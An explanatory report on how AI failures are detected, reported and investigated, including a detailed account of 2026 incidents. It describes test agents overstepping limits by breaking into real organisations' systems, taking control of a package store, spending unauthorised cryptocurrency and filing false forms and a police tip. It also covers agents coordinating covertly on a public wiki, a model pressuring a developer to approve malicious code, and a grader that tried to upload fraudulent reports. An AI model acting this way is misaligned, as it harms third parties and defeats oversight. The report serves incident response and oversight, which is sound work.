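# How societies can detect AI deployments that are going wrong: reporting, surveillance and investigation

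## What counts as an AI failure and who is placed to see it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside the limits that people had set for it. It could be a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, or an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as browsing or running code) getting into a computer its operator never meant it to touch. Several groups try to notice such events: the developers that build AI models, the deployers that use them in products and services, government agencies, people who run public databases, researchers and journalists. The field is young enough that in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in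 AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

### Why testing before release misses failures

Before release, developers test their models with evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Both check under controlled conditions for failures that somebody has already thought of. Once a model is released, people attack it and use it for purposes that nobody planned for, and it behaves in ways that did not appear in testing.

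The system also changes on its way to the public. A deployer may fine-tune a model (train it further on its own data), connect it to customer records and give it to people who use it in unexpected ways. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a record of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, traces many harmful behaviours to interactions between these layers, which documentation of the original model cannot fully capture. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time, though the theory does not provide a rate for AI. The case for monitoring systems in use needs only the weaker claim, made in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), that even perfectly designed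 safety policies will not prevent all substantial harm.

Some incidents happen before release. Companies use new models in-house for research. According to The Future Society, dangerous behaviour often appears first during this internal use, and outsiders have no right to documentation. An agent in training may also be connected to the live internet. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals mainly with this stage. It is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity.

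### Who sees what

When something does go wrong, each party holds a different piece of the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own logs, alerts and test results | Harm outside its own systems; rivals' logs |
| Deployer | Effects on its customers; its own changes to the model | The model's training and known weaknesses |
| User | One conversation or task, and what came of it | The cause; whether others had the same experience |
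| Affected third party | The damage | Often, that an AI system had any part in it |
| Insider | Internal warnings, and what managers did about them | Much of the harm outside the company |
| Outside researcher | The behaviour of released models; data left in the open | Private logs; unreleased models |
| Regulator | Whatever companies file and complainants send | Running systems; often, the meaning of technical filings |

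The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses typically prevent AI developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. Nobody can then tell whether a harm came from the base model, the fine-tuning or the product around it, and each company can plausibly say that the fault began elsewhere. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called "detection asymmetry". A developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon but not see what the user did next, while the people who could judge the harm never see the conversation.

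Some failures would go undetected even with full access to every developer's logs. One of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues examined was such a failure, a cluster of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered it. Automated monitors also miss ordinary technical faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for harm to people outside the service, because engineers build monitors to detect technical faults.

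Governments have often split technical expertise and legal power between different bodies. AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models with developers' consent, have technical staff but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Regulators with legal powers often lack the staff to interpret the information they receive.

### Why the pieces stay apart

A company that reports a failure risks bad press, lawsuits and official scrutiny. A candid report sets out what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Much of the benefit also goes to other companies. If one developer explains how its agent left a test environment, its competitors can check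 their own systems for the same weakness without harming their own reputations. Each company therefore does best when the others report and it keeps quiet. Companies willing to share may also hold back for fear of breaking antitrust law.

Gomez and colleagues cite the developers' weak incentive as a reason for mandatory reporting. The experts in London saw drawbacks in every option. They expected a purely mandatory scheme to produce thin reports written for compliance, a punitive one to discourage disclosure, and a voluntary one to miss serious harms.

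### From event to warning

An early warning depends on a series of steps, and if one fails, the later ones can't happen. An event leaves a trace, someone recognises the event as a failure, and that person or company reports it. Somebody else pools the report with others like it, investigators establish the cause, and a warning reaches people who can act.

AI failures go unrecognised when nobody is looking for them, when monitors raise more alerts than staff can check, or when each event is too small to matter alone. According to Gomez and colleagues, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. On a five-point severity scale, a single image might score two or three, and the whole episode four or five. Psychological harm is even harder to isolate. OpenAI has disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk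 factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but nobody can say whether a person would have suffered the harm without a particular conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition" because it has no clear beginning or end and no single incident to report.

Reporting can fail even after a danger is recognised. In another case from Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Their own test for which incidents to escalate excludes this case, because the AI system gave OpenAI a chance to detect the danger but did not cause it. Legal triggers are a further obstacle because most apply only after harm has occurred.

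Reports can be pooled only if they use the same definitions. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for certain conditions, whereas Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude. These measures overlap but can't be added together. Even dates may not be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one company may enter the day of the repair and another the day the harm stopped.

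Public collections also miss failures. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically sorting news stories, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of the total. The monitor has no entry for a failure that no news outlet covers. It also gathers articles for only four days after an event, and later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A failure that comes to light in stages over several months may therefore appear as several events.

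Investigators who receive a case often cannot tell which system was involved, how the deployer had modified it or where else it is running. Sidhu and colleagues add that an agent's stored memory may not be good enough to reconstruct its sequence of actions.

Who is responsible for the warning is still unsettled. The US government held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. The October guidance includes coordination with affected parties among its ten practices, but developers don't have to follow any of them. Parnes argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

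### Measuring the delay

Even an unbroken chain can be slow, and the delay has separate parts:

- **Detection lag** is the time from an event to the moment when someone able to act recognises it as a failure.
- **Notification lag** is the time from recognition to telling the affected party or the authority.
- **Disclosure lag** is the time from recognition to telling the public.

Hoefer similarly separates detection from notification in the case of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. The company detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October, so most of the delay came before detection. Better monitoring might have saved two months, while a stricter notification deadline would have saved days.

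Average detection lags probably understate the real delay, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Companies also have some choice over which date they count as the date of recognition. An engineer may notice an odd log entry weeks before a manager agrees to call it a failure, and a company that counts from the later date reports a shorter notification lag.

### Which events qualify

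The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of four kinds: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an AI hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that harm is already the central concept in technical standards and regulations on incidents, and that the wording lets each country decide which events to pursue.

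The AI Incident Database, a public archive, uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. They record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. The archive records a danger that has not yet led to a qualifying event as an "issue".

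Under the October 2026 US guidance, a control incident need not involve harm. The guidance covers agents built on highly capable AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these define the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event counts whether or not it affects an outside party. A near miss stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work, so each developer has to judge what "significant" means.

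A near miss in the American sense can therefore be two steps away from harm, because the agent only almost crossed a boundary, and crossing it might have hurt nobody. This makes the guidance better suited to early warning than a definition based on harm, but it also produces more reports to sort. The guidance also misses a large class of failures. For example, a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions while staying within every limit its operator set has not caused a control incident.

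In an invented case, a developer is training an agent to fill in forms on a copy of a city's housing-benefit website. When the copy fails to load, the agent finds the real website and submits a change-of-income form there for a made-up tenant. A clerk can't find any such person and deletes the form. The table applies the choices above to this event and some variations on it.

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | US guidance |
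|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk deletes the form | Hazard at most | At most an issue | Control incident, if "significant" |
| The name matches a real tenant, and the clerk phones her before stopping payment | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Control incident, if "significant" |
| The real tenant loses a month's benefit | Incident, if the loss counts as harm to property or a breach of her rights | Incident | Control incident |
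| The developer's own firewall blocks the form | Hazard at most | Usually not near harm | Near miss |
| An attacker's hidden text sends the agent to the real site, and the tenant loses her benefit | Incident, on the same condition | Incident | Not primarily a control incident |

In the original version, the clerk sees a junk form with nothing to connect it to an AI system. No newspaper has a story, so neither the OECD's monitor nor the AI Incident Database has anything to record. The only evidence that an agent sent the form is in the developer's log. The city learns what happened only if someone at the developer reads the log, decides that one stray form is "significant", and chooses to follow voluntary guidance. Anthropic disclosed a real case much like this invented one, involving visa applications, in October 2026.

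## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that AI agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers or acted on outside websites without permission. Some of these events had happened months earlier. The companies, the affected organisations and the press have since published enough dates to estimate how long each event went unrecognised and to work out who noticed it first.

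### Hugging Face and the signs in May

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

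Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its staff could tell that autonomous agents were responsible but, as Scientific American reported, they did not know which model was running them. OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data.

Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and comparing it by phone was enough to connect the break-in to the test. OpenAI told the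 public on July 21.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first signs much earlier, to May 8, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared store of software packages. On May 12 an agent in another run left a note there for other agents. Others found the notes and replied, and the store became an improvised message board. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

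On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to the hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents carried on until the package store crashed late on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, so the responders took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

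Before the break-in at Hugging Face began, one team had seen the behaviour and two alerts had led to investigations. Even after the crash, the incident response leaders did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its own account is the main evidence on this point, because METR's inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents or how OpenAI investigated them.

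### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each one, a Claude model taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional target had got into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

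It managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's automated security removed it about an hour later. The removal stopped the package from spreading further, but nobody traced it to an AI test at Anthropic as a result.

Because the review was done quickly, it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been less severe ones.

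Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend). It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The company attributes its earlier overconfidence partly to wanting to publish quickly. A first report made within a week can be wrong about both the number of incidents and their cause, so someone has to update it.

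### Gemini and the outside tester

Irregular, an outside company, built the tests behind all four Anthropic incidents and also tested models for other developers. In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during one of Irregular's exercises. Irregular says it notified the "relevant labs" in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings on July 27, which may well have prompted Irregular to warn its other customers.

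Google did not disclose the incidents at that point. It confirmed them on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had found out about them. A Google vice president said the company had made sure the three organisations knew. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. A company that publishes only the cases it regards as misalignment would therefore have had no reason to publish these.

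Two more cases emerged in the same weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model had broken into a real company with the same name as a fictional target. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an Anthropic model had created online profiles to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code, but the developer did not approve it.

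### The German wiki

The attack on Hugging Face also prompted outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, to look for traces that AI agents might have left elsewhere on the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked an AI model to suggest kinds of website where agents might be able to post, and then checked such sites. This led them to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

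OpenAI's agents had been using a public wiki to swap answers to timed tasks. Researchers counted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Many of the pages no longer existed, but the researchers could rebuild them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

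The posts on DSEwiki began on May 24. A human moderator had spotted them by June 2 and started deleting them as spam, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* says nobody noticed until late August. Many of the posts were signed by self-described agents, but a volunteer deleting spam has little reason to ask which company's software wrote it. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned briefly on July 1 and 2.

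Willison presumes that the posting stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI knew enough to intervene more than ten weeks before the researchers published on September 4. Sources told Reuters, which broke the story that day, that the company discovered the incident later than that, though still weeks before publication. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story and, according to Fortune (2026), did not say when it had learned of it. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident.

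The report's publication prompted more people to search, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites within days. One of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new evidence pointed to activity both before and after the period their report covered.

### OpenAI's backlog and the Medicare portal

In mid-September, OpenAI opened a public page of incidents under a voluntary framework. It started with six incidents and listed 19 by October 16. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, the earliest from January and the latest from October 6. However, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), one of the first six covers invented citations and includes an example from October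 2025.

OpenAI added four cases in the week of October 16. All four happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, from June 26, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. In another, which the company rated critical, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. A second AI model was grading the agent's work at the time but did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem.

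Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

### The false tip and the visa forms

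Anthropic published a further set of cases on October 9. It had instructed one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved homicide, and on July 18 the model used its form to submit an invented sighting. Police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the false tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28. Because the spam filter had caught the tip, the police had no reason to ask where it came from.

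The same disclosure covered 20 visa applications that Claude models had filed through a US State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and nineteen to August, and says that the government had processed none of them when they came to light. The August applications were filed after Anthropic had searched its logs for the July report and promised closer monitoring of its tests. That search had concentrated on hacking exercises, and the applications came from a different kind of test.

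### How long recognition took

In the table, "recognised" is the date when the developer, or the company running its tests, understood that its agents were responsible. Where only a month is known, the lag is a range from the fewest to the most days possible.

| Incident | Event | Recognised | Affected party told | Made public | Days from event to recognition | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
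| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 | 10 |
| German wiki | From May 24 | Weeks before publication | – | September 4 | – | 103 |
| Anthropic, earliest of first three | April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 85–114 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | – | August 31 or later | 182–242 | 212 or more |
| Gemini | May | Late July | – | September 18 | 51–91 | 110–140 |
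| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | – | October 12–16 | 67–96 | 108–112 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | Early October | October 9 | 72 | 83 |
| First visa application | May | – | – | October 9 | – | 131–161 |
| Medicare portal | June | – | September | – | – | – |

The median detection lag for the six incidents with usable recognition dates is between 70 and 94 days. The median would not change if the Hugging Face case were counted from the victim's own discovery, which came at most five days after the break-in began. The median time from event to publication, across eight incidents, is between 106 and 116 days.

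The later steps were usually much quicker. The median disclosure lag, from recognition to telling the public, is 11 days across the five incidents where it can be calculated. The lag ranges from one day for Hugging Face to seven or eight weeks for Gemini. Only three incidents have a clear notification lag. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, Anthropic told the organisations in its first three cases after three days, and Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within 11 days.

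In most of these incidents, as with the police tip, the delay came mainly before anyone responsible knew there was something to report. The exceptions are Gemini and the German wiki. Google had known about the former for at least seven weeks, and OpenAI had apparently known about the latter for several, so a reporting deadline could have made a real difference in those two cases.

These figures depend on dates that the companies chose. Hugging Face has the shortest detection lag in the table because the lag is measured from the break-in. If it were measured from the first note on the message board, it would be 69 days, and for the last 55 of those days at least one team inside OpenAI had already seen part of the problem.

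### Who noticed first

Apart from the Medicare breach, the table lists eight incidents or groups of incidents. The first person to notice something wrong was often not the one who told the public.

| Observer | First to notice | First to make it public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 5 |
| Affected organisation | 2 | 1 |
| Outside testing company | 1 | 0 |
| Outside researchers | 0 | 1 |
| Journalists | 0 | 1 |
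| Users or regulators | 0 | 0 |

The two affected organisations are Hugging Face and the German wiki, whose moderator noticed the posts but did not recognise what they were. If the May warning signs were counted as part of the Hugging Face incident, it would move to the developer's row, leaving six incidents there and one in the row for affected organisations. The Gemini entry is based on Irregular's statement that it notified the developers.

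Developers were better at detecting the incidents partly because they held the best evidence. The incidents happened during tests, and the companies had kept transcripts of what their models did. Most of the affected organisations had only a strange login or a junk form to go on, if they noticed anything at all. But keeping transcripts did not ensure that anyone read them. Nobody examined Anthropic's records of the April incident for about three months, until a rival's announcement gave the company a reason to look. Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing files for an outside investigator.

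Hugging Face's decision to publish on July 16 had an unusually large effect. The company did not yet know who had attacked it and could have waited to find out. Because it published, OpenAI could match its own evidence against the announcement. OpenAI might have made the connection anyway, since its staff found the stolen credentials themselves. The disclosure that followed led to Anthropic's review and probably, through Irregular, to Google's discovery. The researchers who found the German wiki also began their search because of the attack.

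### What the sample leaves out

These tables include only incidents that somebody found and made public. They can't show what share of all incidents is detected, because nobody knows the total. Anthropic's first search offers a small hint, since it found three of the four serious break-ins that the company now knows about. But this is a very small sample from one company and one type of test, and the fourth break-in came to light only because staff happened to return to the files.

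Slow detections from recent months are missing too, which pulls the medians down. An incident from September that takes 100 days to recognise would still be unknown in early December. OpenAI published its October 6 case, in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, within ten days. This might mean that the company's monitoring has improved, as it says, or only that the slower October cases have yet to surface. Similarly, the concentration of cases in May and June could mean that agents misbehaved more often in those months, or only that investigators have had more time to search them.

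The incidents are not independent either. The four Anthropic break-ins and Gemini's entry into three companies all arose from Irregular's tests, and Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind incidents at other developers. One supplier's mistakes therefore strongly affect any average. The count of who noticed first also depends on developers' willingness to publish. OpenAI's page would add many more cases to the developer's row, but a developer's page about itself will mostly contain what that developer found.

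This is mainly a record of training and testing at a handful of companies that had complete transcripts and strong reasons to search them after July. It provides little evidence about agents working inside businesses, where the logs may belong to a customer who isn't checking them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, but it too can include only cases that someone documented. The agents' activity on the German wiki was easier to reconstruct than it would have been in most places an agent might reach, because the wiki was public and kept a history of every edit. The researchers would have found nothing if the agents had written to a private database with no such history.

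## What developers must record and watch

Most outside reporting of AI failures starts from a developer's own records. In August, Anthropic could discover a break-in from January only because it still had the transcripts. The Philadelphia police would probably never have learned who sent their false tip if the company had deleted its test logs.

### From a log entry to a decision

A useful log of an agent's work contains the instructions it received, the text it generated, each tool it used and what the tool returned. It also includes the time, the model version and the credentials used. In a bare list of actions, the stray housing-benefit form from the earlier example differs from the others only in its web address. An investigator also needs the text the agent generated moments earlier, which contains the explanation for the difference.

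The log must also be quick to use in an emergency. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice to US federal agencies that focuses on whether they can use their logs during an attack. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing each AI system's service accounts, access keys and "delegation tokens" (credentials for acting on someone else's behalf) before anything goes wrong. Without such a list, an investigator who finds a strange login can't easily tell whether a person or an agent logged in.

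The next step is to pick out the log entries that a person should review. Simple rules can find some of them. For example, if an agent may contact only certain addresses, software can raise an alert whenever it tries another. Rules work less well for behaviour that nobody expected, such as agents leaving notes for each other in a store of software packages, so developers also use AI models to read the logs. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). AI monitors miss some failures, and the models they watch can sometimes evade them.

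People therefore remain an important source of alerts. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier figure that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents studied. A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed those incidents or learned of them later.

A staff member then has to decide whether an alert shows a real failure and how serious it is. The form on the housing website would get a low severity score, since the action was small and the clerk deleted the form. But if the agent submitted 20 forms and a different person scored each one, the developer might record 20 trivial events and never notice the pattern.

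The last step is deciding whether to stop the agent and whom to tell. The response to OpenAI's June 27 alert failed at this step. A rule written in advance can remove some of that discretion, for example by requiring a pause whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission.

### The ten federal practices

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), organises this work into ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that it particularly emphasises unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. For each practice, the right-hand column of the table gives an event from 2026 to which it would have been relevant.

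| Stage | Practice | Relevant event |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Limit what agents can reach | OpenAI's agents turned a package store into a message board |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and procedures ready | OpenAI's response leaders did not know about the board |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Anthropic left its April transcripts unread for three months |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | An AI grader did not consistently flag the taking of hospital data |
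| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence | Anthropic still had its January transcripts in August |
| Respond | 6. Contain and shut down the activity | OpenAI let a run continue after the June 27 alert |
| Recover | 7. Check containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents were online a day later |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Anthropic managed to reach two of three organisations |
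| Report | 9. Tell the government | Australia learned of a June breach in September |
| Report | 10. Tell the public | OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after a news report |

Some of the preparation also makes detection easier. The agencies recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a single monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of permitted destinations. If the gateway works, developers have only one exit to watch. They should also look for places where agents could leave messages or copies of themselves, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

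Ordinary security tools are only partly suited to detecting control incidents. The agencies say that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. A break-in by an AI agent can therefore be a control incident for its developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim. A company used to watching for intruders now has to watch what its own agents do to other people. An agent might also do things that aren't hacking, such as moving machinery, contacting strangers or spending money without permission.

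The agencies have also described the threshold inconsistently. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance also counts actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that followed the press release might not log notes like the early ones on OpenAI's message board, which were the best warning of what came later.

The guidance recommends using computing infrastructure once and then discarding it where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for later ones. But a developer that wipes a machine as soon as it stops a misbehaving agent may lose the files that show what the agent did, so it needs to copy the machine's contents first. Developers do not yet have a settled federal standard for such evidence. After its May workshop, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects for future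 work.

**Inbound channels.** The agencies also want developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents and supply information. An email address alone would achieve little, because whoever reads the messages must be able to search the logs by time and by the address of the victim's server. Outsiders also need to know which developer to contact, and the German wiki's moderator had no easy way to find out.

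Victims can prepare as well. A readiness checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, covers the case where a supplier's internal test breaches a customer's systems. The customer should know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers.

**Notification.** Telling affected parties, telling the government and telling the public are three separate practices, which makes sense because each group has different needs. A victim needs to know quickly which accounts and files are at risk, even if the cause is unclear. A government agency may want to warn others about the same weakness, and the public account can wait until the weakness is fixed. Johnson adds that the guidance calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart work, and for developers to be more open to independent auditors. Critics quoted in the same article object that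 OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, instead of established incident response firms.

Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed, and there is a good case for this. The developer keeps the logs, scores the severity and decides whether an event is significant enough to report. Because the guidance is voluntary, an organisation whose systems an agent has entered cannot use it to demand the transcript. In the guidance's defence, most of the organisations affected in 2026 did not know that an AI agent had been in their systems and could not have asked for help until somebody told them, so better monitoring by developers would have helped them. It would not have helped them much once they had been told and needed evidence and perhaps money for repairs.

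### Tracing an agent to its source

A victim's logs usually show the internet address an intruder connected from. That address often belongs to a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of customers. The victim has to persuade the cloud company to identify the customer, who may be a deployer using another company's model. If so, the deployer has to work out which of its agents was running at the time. Any of these companies may be slow to answer.

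An agent identifier could shorten this search. It is a code attached to each request an agent makes, containing the responsible organisation's name, a contact address and a reference number for that run. The victim sends the number to the address, and someone at the organisation looks up the transcript. The number can be random, so that only the company holding the logs can connect it to a user.

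Anyone could forge a plain-text label, so a stronger version uses a digital signature. The developer signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the receiving website uses to check the signature. Having the gateway add the signature is safer than relying on the agent, which might leave it out.

Identifiers would have been most useful where agents used websites normally, as with the visa forms, the police tip and the wiki. They would be less reliable for a break-in, because an agent that bypasses the gateway also bypasses the signature. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to rely on accidental identifiers, a server name on one side and stolen credentials on the other. Websites could also use identifiers to block all AI agents, which would give deployers a commercial reason to remove the identifiers.

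### Learning from how users react

Rules and monitors mostly look for failures that somebody has described in advance. In January 2026, OpenAI published a method of looking for others. It starts from the idea that people react when a model disappoints them, even if they don't realise what went wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*).

An AI model searches past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse. It assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and scores the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. AI models then group the findings by common theme. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

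In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only after the user ran the code and complained. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would work in the background, let the user wait for hours and then said it couldn't do the work.

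OpenAI checked the method by using it to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and it reproduced well-known differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real behaviour, but weaker evidence that they find most unknown failures. More capable judges did better, with GPT-5's severity scores closer to those of human experts than the scores of two older models, o3 and o1. Today's models are probably better still.

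The method depends on users showing distress. It may therefore miss a user who enjoys having a delusion confirmed, or harm to a third party who isn't in the conversation. Sheahan gives the example of a user who wanted help with increasingly intense pleas for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The method would also have helped little in finding the agent incidents of 2026, since most happened in tests with no user to react.

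### False alarms and missed cases

Two measures of how well a monitor works are precision, the share of its alerts that are real, and recall, the share of real cases it catches. OpenAI combined them in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum and is high only when both are high.

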